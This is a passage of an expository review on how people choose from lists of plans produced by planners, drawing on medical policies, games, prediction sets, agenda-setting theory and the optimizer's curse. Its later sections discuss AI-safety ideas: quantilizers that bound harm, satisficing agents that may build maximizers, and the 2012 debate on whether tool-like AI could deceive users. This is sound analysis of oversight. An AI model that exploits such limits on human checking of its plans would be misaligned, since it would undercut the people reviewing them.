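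The study was small and exploratory, and its designers left firm tests of their hypotheses to later work. It also concerned explanations people write, which may not be the ones that help them choose. But a dispatcher can check an explanation like the weight limit. If engineers have since strengthened the bridge, the large truck may be just as good, and the planner's ranking is out of date.

The method is less useful if the alternative is better for a reason the task doesn't include. If the driver prefers the large truck because its seat is more comfortable, the planner can only explain why that truck is slower. Krarup and colleagues note that such an exchange may reveal a missing preference, but the user has to recognise it.

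Sometimes a simple description of how the plans differ is enough. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, consider a robot that is asked for a drink and has to choose between plans for fetching different drinks. Their system records each plan's cost, expected duration and number of tasks in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. It then uses logical rules to work out which plan has the lower cost, the shorter expected duration or fewer tasks, and which is better overall.

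A second program turns these comparisons into text, including only the facts on which the plans differ. The user can choose the level of detail. In tests on several planning tasks, the program's accounts used less information and took less time to communicate than those of an earlier program. The tests used objective measures, so they don't show whether a listener would make a better choice.

The robot can use the comparison to justify its decision or to ask for help, since the person may prefer the plan it ranked lower. For the traveller with three plans, such a comparison would show that the fast plan saves 8 hours compared with the cheap one and costs 8 more. The traveller can decide whether the time is worth the money without knowing what causes this difference.

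## Experiments on people choosing from a machine's shortlist

No published experiment seems to have compared the choices of people given a set of plans from a top-k, top-quality or diverse planner with those of people given a single plan. *Visualizations for an Explainable Planning Agent* (2017) describes an interface that shows users the three best plans for a task, and suggests that their choices could reveal preferences that are hard to model explicitly. This suggestion isn't evidence that people choose well with the interface. Nguyen and colleagues compared planning methods, assuming a user who chooses perfectly.

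In the few studies where people used a planner, the researchers usually supplied the preferences. For *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, 131 people worked with a planner over several rounds; 65 could read explanations built from templates and 66 could read ones from a language model. Each earned a bonus of up to £5 based on their best score, so the researchers had already decided which plans were good. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, participants read a short profile of an invented traveller's priorities and chose between two travel plans for that traveller.

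*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) explains why researchers score the plans. In many fields, only experts have their own preferences about plans, and experts are hard to recruit. Online participants without preferences would find the differences between plans meaningless. The paper acknowledges that scoring the plans contradicts its assumption that a formula can't capture what users want. If a formula could, the planner could optimise it, and users wouldn't need a set of plans.

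Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from people choosing other things, such as a next action, a route or a label for a picture.

### Sets of next actions

A system can offer several actions instead of whole plans, wait to see what happens, and then offer several more. This suits medicine, where nobody knows in advance how a patient will respond. The usual mathematical tool is a policy, which gives one action for every state. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014) replaced the single action with a set from which the doctor picks. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) calls this a set-valued policy.

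In this work, actions earn rewards instead of having costs. Let V\*(s) be the highest total reward that anyone can expect from state s onwards, and let V(s) be the expected total if the person always picks the worst action on offer. A set-valued policy is near-optimal with margin ε if

V(s) ≥ (1 − ε) × V\*(s) for every state s.

The doctor can then choose for any reason, or for none, and the expected total stays within the margin.

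Tang and colleagues point out that if the sets include every action that would keep the total within the margin given optimal later choices, the total may still fall outside it, because the later choices will also come from sets. Suppose a treatment has three steps, and each step offers an action worth 10 points and another worth 8. The best total is 30, so a margin of 10% allows no total below 27. An 8 at step 1 followed by two 10s gives 28, which is acceptable. At step 2, an 8 followed by a 10 gives 18 of the remaining 20 points, which is exactly 10% less and so also acceptable. But a doctor who takes both 8s ends up with 26, which is below the limit.

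| How the sets are built | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that later choices are optimal | 10 or 8 | 10 or 8 | 10 | 26 |
| Assume the worst later choices on offer, working back from the end | 10 | 10 or 8 | 10 | 28 |
| Offer the choice at step 1 instead | 10 or 8 | 10 | 10 | 28 |
| Assume that later choices always lose the full 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The second row follows Tang and colleagues' method, and the last follows a cautious rule from Milani Fard and Pineau, which here leaves the doctor no choice. The second and third rows each stay within the margin, but merging them gives the first row, which exceeds it. Milani Fard and Pineau give a similar example of two acceptable policies that cannot be merged. Allowing a choice at one step uses up some of the loss the margin permits, leaving too little for a choice at another step, so whoever builds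 the sets also decides when the doctor gets to choose.

A bound can instead apply to the whole plan. If the total must be at least 27, four plans qualify: the one with three 10s and the three with a single 8. The planner counts every small loss before listing a plan, so the losses can't add up unnoticed. But the doctor has to keep to one plan, because taking the 8 at step 1 from one listed plan and the 8 at step 2 from another gives 26 again.

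The list also includes the plan with an 8 at step 3. No near-optimal policy allows that plan, because 8 is 20% below the 10 points available at that step. Tang and colleagues apply the margin to every state because a loss that is acceptable for a fairly healthy patient could be devastating for a very sick one.

Both groups tried their methods on medical records. Milani Fard and Pineau used a depression trial with more than 4,000 patients and 19 treatments. At the second stage of treatment, a margin of 2% gave the doctor two to four options for each level of severity, compared with one when no loss was allowed. Tang and colleagues used the records of 20,940 patients with sepsis and 25 combinations of fluids and drugs. With a margin of 5%, half the patient states had more than one option, and healthier states had more options on average.

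Some of the sepsis sets included both very high doses and no treatment as nearly equivalent options. Tang and colleagues suggest that the patients concerned may be so ill that either option leads to a similar outcome. Their rewards counted only survival, so the doctor has to weigh any other differences between the two. The 5% margin is only a target here, because they proved the guarantee for processes that never return to an earlier state and have no negative rewards. Neither group had doctors choose from its sets.

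### Do people do better with a narrowed choice?

Milani Fard and Pineau tested set-valued policies on people using a game. Players recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk had ten clicks to move around a schools' edition of Wikipedia and scored a hit for each page they reached that contained a target word. Some players had no help. Others saw highlighted words from a set-valued policy with a 10% margin, but could click on any word. The computer, playing alone, clicked on words from the single best action. Each group of players had 67 to 123 people.

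| Target word | Computer alone | People alone | People with hints | Gain from hints | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 36% | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 15% | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 20% | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 8% | 0.46 |

People with hints did better than either people or the computer alone, although for the word "animal", where the computer played badly, the gain could easily be due to chance. The researchers planned to use seven words but collected enough data for only four. No group saw hints based on only the single best action, so the experiment doesn't show whether a set of options is better than one recommendation.

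*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on narrowed choices. Its 1,600 participants each played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may then spread to neighbouring tiles. The player tries to save as many tiles as possible.

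An AI agent trained on the game scores every burning tile from 0 to 1. Every tile except the best then gets a small random boost to its score, and the player can choose only tiles that score within ε of the best. The player can choose any burning tile when ε is 1, but almost always only the highest-scoring one when ε is close to 0. Unlike the margin in a set-valued policy, this ε doesn't limit the total loss. The researchers found the best value of ε by trying many.

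The best value was around 0.1. At that value, people's total reward (roughly minus the number of tiles lost) was 29.65% better than that of people playing without help. It was also 2.31% better than the AI's own (p = 0.01).

Most of the gain came from the AI. If both percentages refer to tiles lost, the AI playing alone lost 28% fewer tiles than unaided people, and letting people choose from its shortlist reduced losses by less than two further percentage points. Apart from chance, the best setting is bound to do at least as well as the AI or the unaided player, because the extreme values of ε reproduce those two cases. The small advantage over the AI may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of many settings after seeing the results.

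Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one toy game. Every player in the game has the same goal, and the AI was trained on that goal. Plan sets are usually meant for a different situation, in which a dispatcher, for example, gets several plans because the planner may lack information about the dispatcher's preferences. The experiment shows that a good shortlist can stop people making bad moves, but it doesn't test whether people can use a shortlist to supply a preference the AI lacks.

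### When the right answer is not in the set

A program that labels pictures can return a set of possible labels instead of one. A method called conformal prediction adjusts the size of this set so that it contains the right label with a chosen probability, such as 95%. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports evidence that people can use such sets effectively. It also criticises an earlier test in which the experimenters picked the images by hand, partly to highlight cases where the program's first guess was wrong. A set would look better than a single guess on those images.

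People sometimes use the set to check their own answer instead of choosing from it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cites an image-labelling experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which some participants decided on a label themselves and then checked whether the set contained it. A dispatcher might similarly think of using truck 3 and then look for a plan that does. But the dispatcher can conclude something from not finding one only if the set is complete.

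Some systems don't let people choose a label outside the set. This restriction can improve people's average accuracy and still cause harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) defines harm as failing with the set in a case that the person would have got right alone. Suppose an expert working alone labels 80 of 100 scans correctly. With the sets, which contain the right label for 95 scans, the expert labels 90 correctly. But the expert is bound to fail on the five scans whose sets lack the right label, and might have got four of them right alone. Longer sets reduce this harm but give the expert less help.

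The plan sets most like the shortlists in these experiments are lists of explanations, such as the administrator's possible causes for strange traffic, where the next-best answer may not be good enough.

### Choosing between routes and between written plans

People probably encounter sets of plans most often as alternative routes in navigation apps. *Comparing Alternative Route Planning Techniques* (2020) describes a study in which people rated routes in Melbourne, Dhaka and Copenhagen. The routes came from Google Maps and three published methods, Plateaus, Dissimilarity and Penalty. Participants considered all four similar in quality. This suggests that, at least for city routes, how a program generates alternatives may matter less to users than the disputes about plan distance imply.

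The study measured people's opinions of the routes, though, not whether they picked a better one. In one pair, for example, the Google Maps route looked more complicated than the Plateaus route and was slower according to OpenStreetMap data, but faster according to Google's. A person comparing the two on OpenStreetMap's times might reject the faster route.

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) compares the plans people prefer with the plans that help them. Participants used plans written by language models to answer multi-step questions. The researchers recorded how well participants did with the plans and which of two plans they thought would help them. The two plans could differ in detail, number of steps and strategy, but neither revealed the answer. The study concludes that training models on people's preferences is misaligned with what helps people.

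This weakens the idea that a planner can learn what users need by watching what they pick. A choice shows which plan looked better to the user, and people can misjudge which plan is better when one has a result they can't yet see. Their choices are probably more reliable when the plans differ in a matter of taste, such as whether to take a bus with a heavy suitcase.

### Do people notice a bad plan?

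Choosing from a set also requires rejecting its bad plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people recognise bad plans written by a language model. In the experiment, 248 participants worked with an assistant on six simulated tasks. The assistant wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could intervene while the assistant carried it out, some could do both and some neither.

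Three of the plans had flaws. The table shows how many participants trusted each plan when they couldn't edit it, how often the assistant succeeded without help, and how the plans scored after other participants edited them.

| Task | Score of original plan, out of 5 | Participants who trusted it | Success without help | Average score after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 80–89% | 0% | 2.3–2.4 |
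| Pay a credit card debt | 3 | 79–89% | 78% | 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90–97% | 44% | 2.7–2.9 |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94–97% | 95% | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book flights | 5 | 84–87% | 98% | 4.6–4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 4.6–4.7 |

On average, these participants trusted the flawed plans and the sound ones equally often, 87% of the time. He and colleagues counted trust as a mistake whenever the plan scored below 5, but trusting a flawed plan wasn't always wrong. The assistant paid the credit card debt correctly in 78% of cases despite the flaw in its plan. Trust was more clearly misplaced in the currency task, where the plan put two transactions into one step. The assistant carried out only one of them and failed every time, yet at least 80% of participants trusted the plan.

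Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. Of the 121 participants who could edit them, 104 changed at least one. Their edits improved the currency plan slightly but made the three sound plans worse, and in the alarm task the success rate fell from around 90% to around 80%. Editing also increased mental demand and frustration. Intervening later sometimes helped more. In the Japan task, where the plan was good but the assistant often picked an unsuitable itinerary, success rose from 6% to 23% when people could correct the choice.

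The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model in 2025, and newer models may make different mistakes. Participants saw only one plan at a time. A second plan that put the two currency transactions in separate steps might have made the flaw obvious, but He and colleagues didn't test this.

More recent studies involve people who check more carefully. The 13 participants in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) worked at an industry research laboratory, used language models at least daily and said they usually verified the output. They revised plans that could contain errors. Their sessions, which covered four tasks and included a tutorial and surveys, lasted 70 to 171 minutes, longer than most people would spend choosing a delivery plan.

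Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits for an agent beforehand, work on the plan with it and watch it as it runs, as well as reviewing its output. Someone who works this way influences the options before seeing them, unlike a user who receives a finished set.

According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions may be tired rather than in favour of them. This risk is greater with a set-valued policy, which requires a choice at every step, than with a planner that requires only one. The study also recommends letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. A planner could use that answer to decide whether to replace a single plan or every plan like it.

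None of these three studies reports how often people accept bad plans from a set. An experiment could measure this by adapting the design of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Its participants handled 18 actions by an agent, 11 that the task required and seven that went too far. Afterwards they reviewed the actions the agent had carried out and identified the ones they hadn't wanted. Researchers could similarly hide a few bad plans in a set and ask people about their choice after they had seen the result.

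### What size, order and omissions do to the choice

There is no good evidence for a single best number of plans. According to the choice overload hypothesis, too many options make people less willing to choose or less satisfied with their choice. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost zero. But the results varied considerably between experiments, from strong overload to a benefit from having more options.

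Overload seems more likely when the options are complex, the decision is difficult and people are unsure what they want. All of these can apply to someone comparing long plans, so a large set of plans may still overload them even though the average effect is zero. A large set can also attract people without serving them well. *Choice Frictions in Large Assortments* finds, in data from a food delivery platform, that a larger selection brought in new customers but made people order less often.

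The best length may also vary from one choice to the next. In the fire game, the best shortlist was of intermediate length, and its length changed from step to step with the AI's scores. This supports using a cost bound instead of a fixed k, but only by analogy.

Order can affect the choice too, but it is hard to predict which positions will benefit. *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays* reports that restaurant customers favour the beginning and end of a menu, people guessing in multiple-choice tests favour the middle, and voters favour the top of the ballot. *Location, Location, Location* most often finds an advantage for the middle option, but sometimes for the first, the last or both. In *Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load*, participants saw artworks one after another and chose their favourites, and fatigue or a distracting task between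 the works reduced the advantage of the early ones.

A top-k planner usually lists its plans from lowest to highest cost, so a user who picks the first plan may be choosing it for its cost or just for its position. Shuffling plans of equal cost for each user would at least keep any one of them from always appearing in the same position.

Adding a plan can change how people choose among the others, even if nobody chooses the new one. *Where are the context effects?* combined 29,538 observations from 23 papers and found that a new option reliably changes how often people choose one existing option relative to another. One example is the attraction effect. Suppose a traveller is choosing between a fast plan that takes 2 hours and costs 10 and a cheap plan that takes 10 hours and costs 2. Adding a plan that takes 3 hours and costs 11 tends to make the fast plan more popular, although it should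 make no difference because it is slower and more expensive than the fast plan. A diverse planner that includes a padded version of one plan may therefore steer people towards the original.

Omissions have the most direct effect, because people can't choose a plan they don't know about. Omissions helped in the fire game because the AI was better than most players at choosing which tiles to leave out. With prediction sets, they cause harm when the person has information that the program lacks. A user who wants a set of plans because the planner may be missing a preference is closer to the prediction-set case.

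## Does choosing from a set move optimization from the planner to the person?

A dispatcher who picks one plan from a list of ten makes the final choice, but the planner has already excluded every plan that isn't on the list. The planner selects by plan cost, while the dispatcher may consider which driver is tired. Comparing their contributions requires measuring how much each one narrows the options.

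### Counting a choice in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a measure that needs an ordering of outcomes from worst to best and a way of counting the possible outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, takes the outcome that a process achieved and counts all the outcomes that rank at least as high. He then compares this number with the total:

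optimization in bits = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good).

Each bit of optimization halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. If only one outcome in a million is at least that good, the process has exerted about 20 bits of optimization.

The same arithmetic can describe a shortlist. A planner that cuts N plans to k does log₂(N/k) bits of narrowing, and a person who picks one of the k does the remaining log₂ k. For example, if the planner lists 10 plans out of 1,000, it does 6.6 bits of the narrowing and the person does 3.3. Doubling the list moves only one bit from the planner to the person.

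These numbers can be very misleading about who made the decision. In the logistics task, choosing one of the 6,602,112 optimal plans takes 22.65 bits. If the planner lists ten plans, it accounts for 19.33 bits and the dispatcher for 3.32. But only 1 of the 22.65 bits determines whether truck 2 or truck 3 does the work, which is all the dispatcher cares about. The other 21.65 determine the order of the actions. If all ten plans use truck 2, the planner has already chosen the truck, and the dispatcher chooses only the order of the actions. If the planner instead lists one plan for each truck, the dispatcher accounts for only 1 bit but chooses the truck.

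Yudkowsky's measure avoids part of this problem because it depends on preferences. All optimal plans have the same cost, so by the planner's standard they are all equally good, and narrowing them to one takes log₂ 1 = 0 bits of optimization. For a dispatcher who wants truck 2 and doesn't care about the order, any plan with truck 2 represents 1 bit of optimization and any plan with truck 3 represents none.

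The result also depends on what counts as a possible outcome. The logistics task has 72 actions, so there are 72²⁰ sequences of 20 actions, or about 123 bits. Hitting an optimal plan among them takes about 101 bits, so the dispatcher's single bit seems negligible. The planner's share would be far smaller if the possible outcomes were only the plans an experienced dispatcher might write by hand. Yudkowsky similarly argues that people give a machine little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. A claim that the planner does 99% of the optimization therefore means little unless it specifies the set of possible outcomes.

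Bits also don't measure how much a choice matters. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly takes one bit. If truck 3 has faulty brakes, the one bit that selects the truck matters more than the 21.65 bits that select the order.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure ignores the number of attempts and mostly reflects the size of the problem. A planner that examines a billion states gets the same score as one that finds the same plan on its first try. Bits can therefore help compare the planner's and the person's contributions to the result, but not the amount of work each did.

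### What each kind of list leaves open

If the cost bound rises to 21 and the subset rule removes needless actions, four plans for the logistics task remain. Truck 2 can carry both packages, truck 3 can carry both, or each truck can carry one, in either of two ways. A complete top-quality set contains all four plans. The planner uses cost only to decide which plans qualify, and the dispatcher makes the whole 2-bit choice among them on any grounds, such as the drivers' hours or the space in each truck. The dispatcher can also use the checks that Katz and colleagues devised to confirm that no plan is missing.

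If there is room for only two plans, the planner has to remove one bit of choice, and different planners remove different bits:

| Rule for the list | Plans listed | What the dispatcher can't choose |
|---|---|---|
| The two cheapest | truck 2 alone, truck 3 alone | splitting the packages |
| The two that share the fewest actions | truck 2 alone, truck 3 alone | splitting the packages |
| One plan for each number of trucks used | one plan with a single truck, one with both | which truck works alone, or which package goes on which truck |

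The bit count is the same for all three lists, but a dispatcher with a tired driver needs one of the first two, and a dispatcher whose two trucks are nearly full needs the last.

In a top-k list, the costs in the planning task determine which plans the person can consider. Someone who thinks the task's cost for an extra drive is too high can re-rank the listed plans, but can't recover the split plans that this cost kept off the list.

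A diverse planner's influence can be harder to notice because each plan it lists stands in for similar plans it leaves out, and a poor choice can lead the person to reject the whole group. Suppose the only listed plan that splits the packages puts the heavier one on the smaller truck. The dispatcher may conclude that splitting is a bad idea, although putting the heavier package on the larger truck would have worked well.

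Even a complete set reflects the choices of whoever wrote the task and set the bound and the dominance relation. The bit count leaves out these choices because it starts from the plans that the task allows.

### Steering a free choice

Whoever decides what goes on a list can influence the result without restricting how anyone chooses from it. Political scientists call this agenda control. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses a simple version. An official proposes a public budget, and if voters reject it, a fallback budget set by law takes effect. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want, but has no power beyond writing the proposal.

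Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend 50 and dislikes overspending by any amount as much as underspending by that amount. If the fallback is 40, the official can get 60, because the voter considers 60 no worse than 40. A fallback of 30 allows a budget of 70, and a fallback of 0 allows 100, twice what the voter wants. In general, if the voter's ideal budget is m and the fallback r is lower, the official can get 2m − r. If the fallback is at or above m, the official can't get more than the fallback.

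This formula assumes the voter dislikes both errors equally. Romer and Rosenthal prove without that assumption that, if the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never reduces the budget the official can get approved and may raise it.

In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department proposes to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can persuade voters to spend on the new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the winning proposal costs so much that every voter would prefer a cheaper one. Their typical agenda setter is a professional, such as a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that more spending would benefit the community.

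Offering a person several plans may not protect them much better than offering one if the builder of the list knows what they like. Suppose the person can rank 100 plans from best to worst, and the builder may list any five. To get a particular plan chosen, the builder lists it with four plans that the person likes less. This works for every plan except the worst four, so the builder can get the person to choose their 96th favourite. The person freely chooses the best of the five listed plans, which is a choice of log₂(5), or 2.3 bits. But 96 of the 100 plans are at least as good, so the result represents only log₂(100/96), or 0.06 bits, of optimization by the person's own standard.

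If the person's fallback is to reject the list and find their 20th favourite plan without help, the builder can't make them accept anything worse. A dispatcher therefore has some protection if they can quickly ask for another plan, such as one that must use truck 3, but much less if the deliveries have to leave in ten minutes.

Romer and Rosenthal draw a similar lesson from proposals to make American agencies justify their whole budgets from zero every few years. These reforms were meant to eliminate wasteful programmes, but if agencies control the budget proposals, the threat of having no programme at all may help them win larger budgets. In the same way, a planning tool that offers only "accept one of these or plan by hand" gives more power to whoever builds the list than a tool that lets the user ask for alternatives.

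The 1978 paper does not test the model's predictions, but it suggests testing them in Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval to exceed a limit based on each district's finances in 1916. If the model is right, districts with a low limit should spend more than otherwise similar districts with a high one, because their voters face a worse fallback if they reject the board's proposal.

*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes a large theoretical literature in which an agenda setter has almost dictatorial influence over people who vote sincerely, but much less over people who vote strategically to outwit the setter. The paper argues that this literature covers too few kinds of agenda, and that the setter has more influence, even over strategic voters, under the kinds used in real legislatures than this literature suggests. A person who picks one plan from one list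 has no later vote to plan for, but if the list has one attractive plan and four poor ones, they can still ask what is missing.

Unlike Romer and Rosenthal's official, a top-k or top-quality planner has no preference about which plan the person picks. It also has little room to bias the list, because the task and the request determine which plans it returns, except possibly when plans tie. A diverse planner has more room, especially if its developers choose the features that define variety. But even a planner that follows fixed rules can return a biased list if the task itself is biased. For example, a haulage company that writes the planning task can assign low action costs to its own trucks, and the planner will then list the plans that use them.

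### Drawing plans at random

A list can also come from sampling instead of searching. Suppose a firm has many schedules that its dispatchers wrote and carried out, and a program draws k of them at random. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn schedule is harmful in some way that the planning task doesn't record. A person can pick a harmful schedule only if at least one of the k is harmful, and the probability of that is

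1 − (1 − p)ᵏ ≤ kp.

With p = 0.001 and k = 10, the probability that at least one schedule in the set is harmful is just under 1%. The person's chance of choosing a harmful schedule can't exceed this, even if they are careless, misunderstand the goal or look for the most harmful schedule. The simpler bound, kp, holds even if the draws aren't independent, as long as each has a probability p of being harmful.

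This resembles the guarantee for a quantilizer, an idea Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. A quantilizer ranks the options in a trusted distribution by a score, then picks at random from the best-scoring fraction. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her result that picking from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of drawing from the trusted distribution directly. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times.

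Cost here means harm that the score may have missed, not plan cost. The quantilizer's limit holds because restricting the choice to the top 10% makes each option in that group ten times as likely as before and removes all the others. In the worst case, all the harmful options are in the top 10%, and the probability of harm rises from p to 10p. A person choosing from ten random draws can't raise it above 10p either. MIRI adds that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected score.

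Both guarantees can be written in bits of selection. Choosing from the top 10%, or picking one of ten, takes about 3.3 bits and multiplies the risk by at most 10. Each further bit doubles that limit. *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that users can adjust the fraction to suit their tolerance for risk, since a smaller fraction makes the quantilizer more effective but also more dangerous.

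A cheapest-first list has no such limit. If a shortcut across land where trucks aren't allowed is the cheapest route in the task, every top-k list includes it (unless it ties with others for last place), and so does every non-empty top-quality set. If only one in a million of the firm's past schedules used that shortcut, ten schedules drawn at random from them would include it with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, while the planner would put it at the top of the list. Only the person could then prevent harm, and most participants in the experiment by He and colleagues trusted a plan that always failed.

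The cost bound doesn't help because it excludes only plans that cost too much. MIRI describes a related objection to satisficing agents, which accept any option above some threshold. Maximizing can be a very effective way to satisfice, so a satisficing agent may build a maximizer. The problem is simpler for planners because the optimal plan always meets the cost bound, however strange it is.

Diverse planning doesn't have this guarantee either, and it may favour unusual plans because they are far from all the others. Starting with random draws would help, but the limit depends on how many plans the program draws, not how many it shows. If it draws 1,000 schedules and lists the five that differ most, the probability of picking a harmful one can be as high as 1,000p (or 1, if that is lower), because the selection program might list exactly the harmful ones.

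### Where a trusted distribution could come from

Past human behaviour is the most obvious source. *When to use quantilization* explains that it might be safe because people who write down what they want may forget to mention some kinds of failure, but they shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make. A dispatcher might never think to write "don't drive across the field" in the planning task, but if the firm's drivers often did so, the dispatcher would probably have noticed the complaints.

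Most firms don't have records of the exact task they face today. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests setting conditions on the output of a generative model, which produces new examples similar to those it learned from, and then sampling from it. A firm could train such a model on its old schedules and sample schedules that fit today's packages. The guarantee would then depend on how often the model's schedules are harmful, which the firm would have to measure separately.

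The distribution has to reflect what people have found acceptable, which is unrelated to the number of ways a plan can be reordered. Sampling from the planning task itself wouldn't work, because plans with many possible orderings would dominate the sample. If one of those plans were harmful, p could be close to 1.

Even good records can become unsafe to rely on when conditions change. If a bridge closed last week, the usual route over it is still the most common one in the firm's history. MIRI acknowledges that quantilization depends strongly on the choice of distribution, and that it does poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

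Repetition also weakens the limit on sampled lists. With p = 0.001 and ten schedules a day, someone who picks a harmful schedule whenever one appears would have a 92% chance of picking at least one within 250 working days. Quantilizing each action separately gives a much weaker guarantee than quantilizing whole plans. If an agent picks from the top 10% at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as in the trusted distribution, which makes the guarantee useless.

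Sampling also gives up some quality in exchange for safety. The best of ten random schedules is, on average, in the top 9% of the distribution, and may be far from optimal. To find a one-in-a-million schedule, a program would need about a million draws, and the probability of harm could then be as high as a million times p. Sampling therefore suits cases where usual practice is already good enough, or where an undetected error would be serious. If ordinary schedules rarely meet the deadline, or a mistake is easy to correct, a cost-based search may be better.

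### Why the chosen plan tends to disappoint

The person choosing from a list also optimizes for an imperfect standard, namely how good each plan looks. Suppose ten plans are equally good, but the person misjudges each of them by a random amount. The errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, so they average zero and are usually between −1 and 1. On average, the person judges every plan correctly. But they pick the plan that looks best, which is the one with the largest error in its favour. The table shows how much they overrate it on average:

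| Plans on the list | Average overrating of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

When a person picks the plan with the best estimate, the result tends to be worse than estimated, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. If the errors in a dispatcher's estimates of arrival times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the best-looking of ten equally fast plans will arrive, on average, about 31 minutes later than estimated. That plan is no slower than the others, but the dispatcher may have promised a customer an arrival time it can't meet.

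Choosing still helps if the plans differ in true quality. When true quality varies as much as the person's errors in judging it, the plan chosen from ten is on average 1.09 better than a typical plan, and the person overrates it by the same amount. With 100 plans, both figures rise to 1.77. But when the true differences are only a fifth as large as the errors, choosing from ten plans gains just 0.06, while the overrating is 1.51. This might happen if a dispatcher guesses which plan is cheapest among plans within a tight cost bound. The dispatcher could gain much more from the same list by choosing based on something the task omits, such as which driver is tired.

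Variety makes the overrating worse, other things being equal. Plans that share many actions also share many of the errors in judging them. If ten plans of 20 actions each have the same 15 actions in common and no others, and each action contributes equally to the error, the overrating falls from 1.54 to 0.77. A diverse list has less overlap, so one of its plans is more likely to look much better than it is. But the real differences between its plans may also be larger, which is the reason to want variety.

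The planner has the same problem with action costs. If the task contains errors, the lowest-cost plans are likely to be ones whose costs are underestimated. With a million equally good plans and independent errors, the underestimate for the plan that looks best would average 4.9 standard deviations. Real plans overlap heavily, so the effect would be smaller, but a planner still compares far more plans than a person can. The person may correct some of these errors, but not those they also believe, such as an outdated estimate of the driving time between two towns.

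A simple precaution is to assess the chosen plan again, using new information if possible. The error in a fresh, independent estimate did not influence the person's choice, so it averages zero. The dispatcher could ask a driver how long the chosen route takes before telling the customer when to expect the delivery.

### Tools that only display their plans

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether advanced AI would be safer if it only showed people its plans. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces this part of his argument.

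Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and lets the user change the settings or ignore the result. A tool calculates which action would score highest on some measure, then explains that action and other high-scoring ones, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Karnofsky sees no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, because it isn't trying to make the user do anything. He also argues that almost all existing software works this way or easily could.

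Karnofsky's argument about deception holds for the planners in this field. They rank plans by plan cost, distance or chosen features, so a plan gains nothing by persuading the reader. But a list can cause harm without deception. His tool still searches for the highest score, so it will find the forbidden shortcut and describe it accurately. His proposal is close to a top-k list, which offers the least protection if the user doesn't notice the problem.

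One objection in Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) is that a route planner doesn't check every route. To save time, it might use a version of A\* that guarantees only that the route is within a certain factor of the optimum. The route it returns then depends on details of the algorithm as well as on the user's goal. Yudkowsky expects the same of any system that solves hard, general problems.

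This objection applies to diverse planners that select from whatever candidates a satisficing planner happens to find, and to top-k planners when they break ties. It doesn't apply to a complete top-quality set, which is the same whichever algorithm finds it. But planners often can't complete such a set, and even the unordered planner by Katz and colleagues failed to finish most of its test tasks. Yudkowsky's own example is Rubik's Cube, where researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer.

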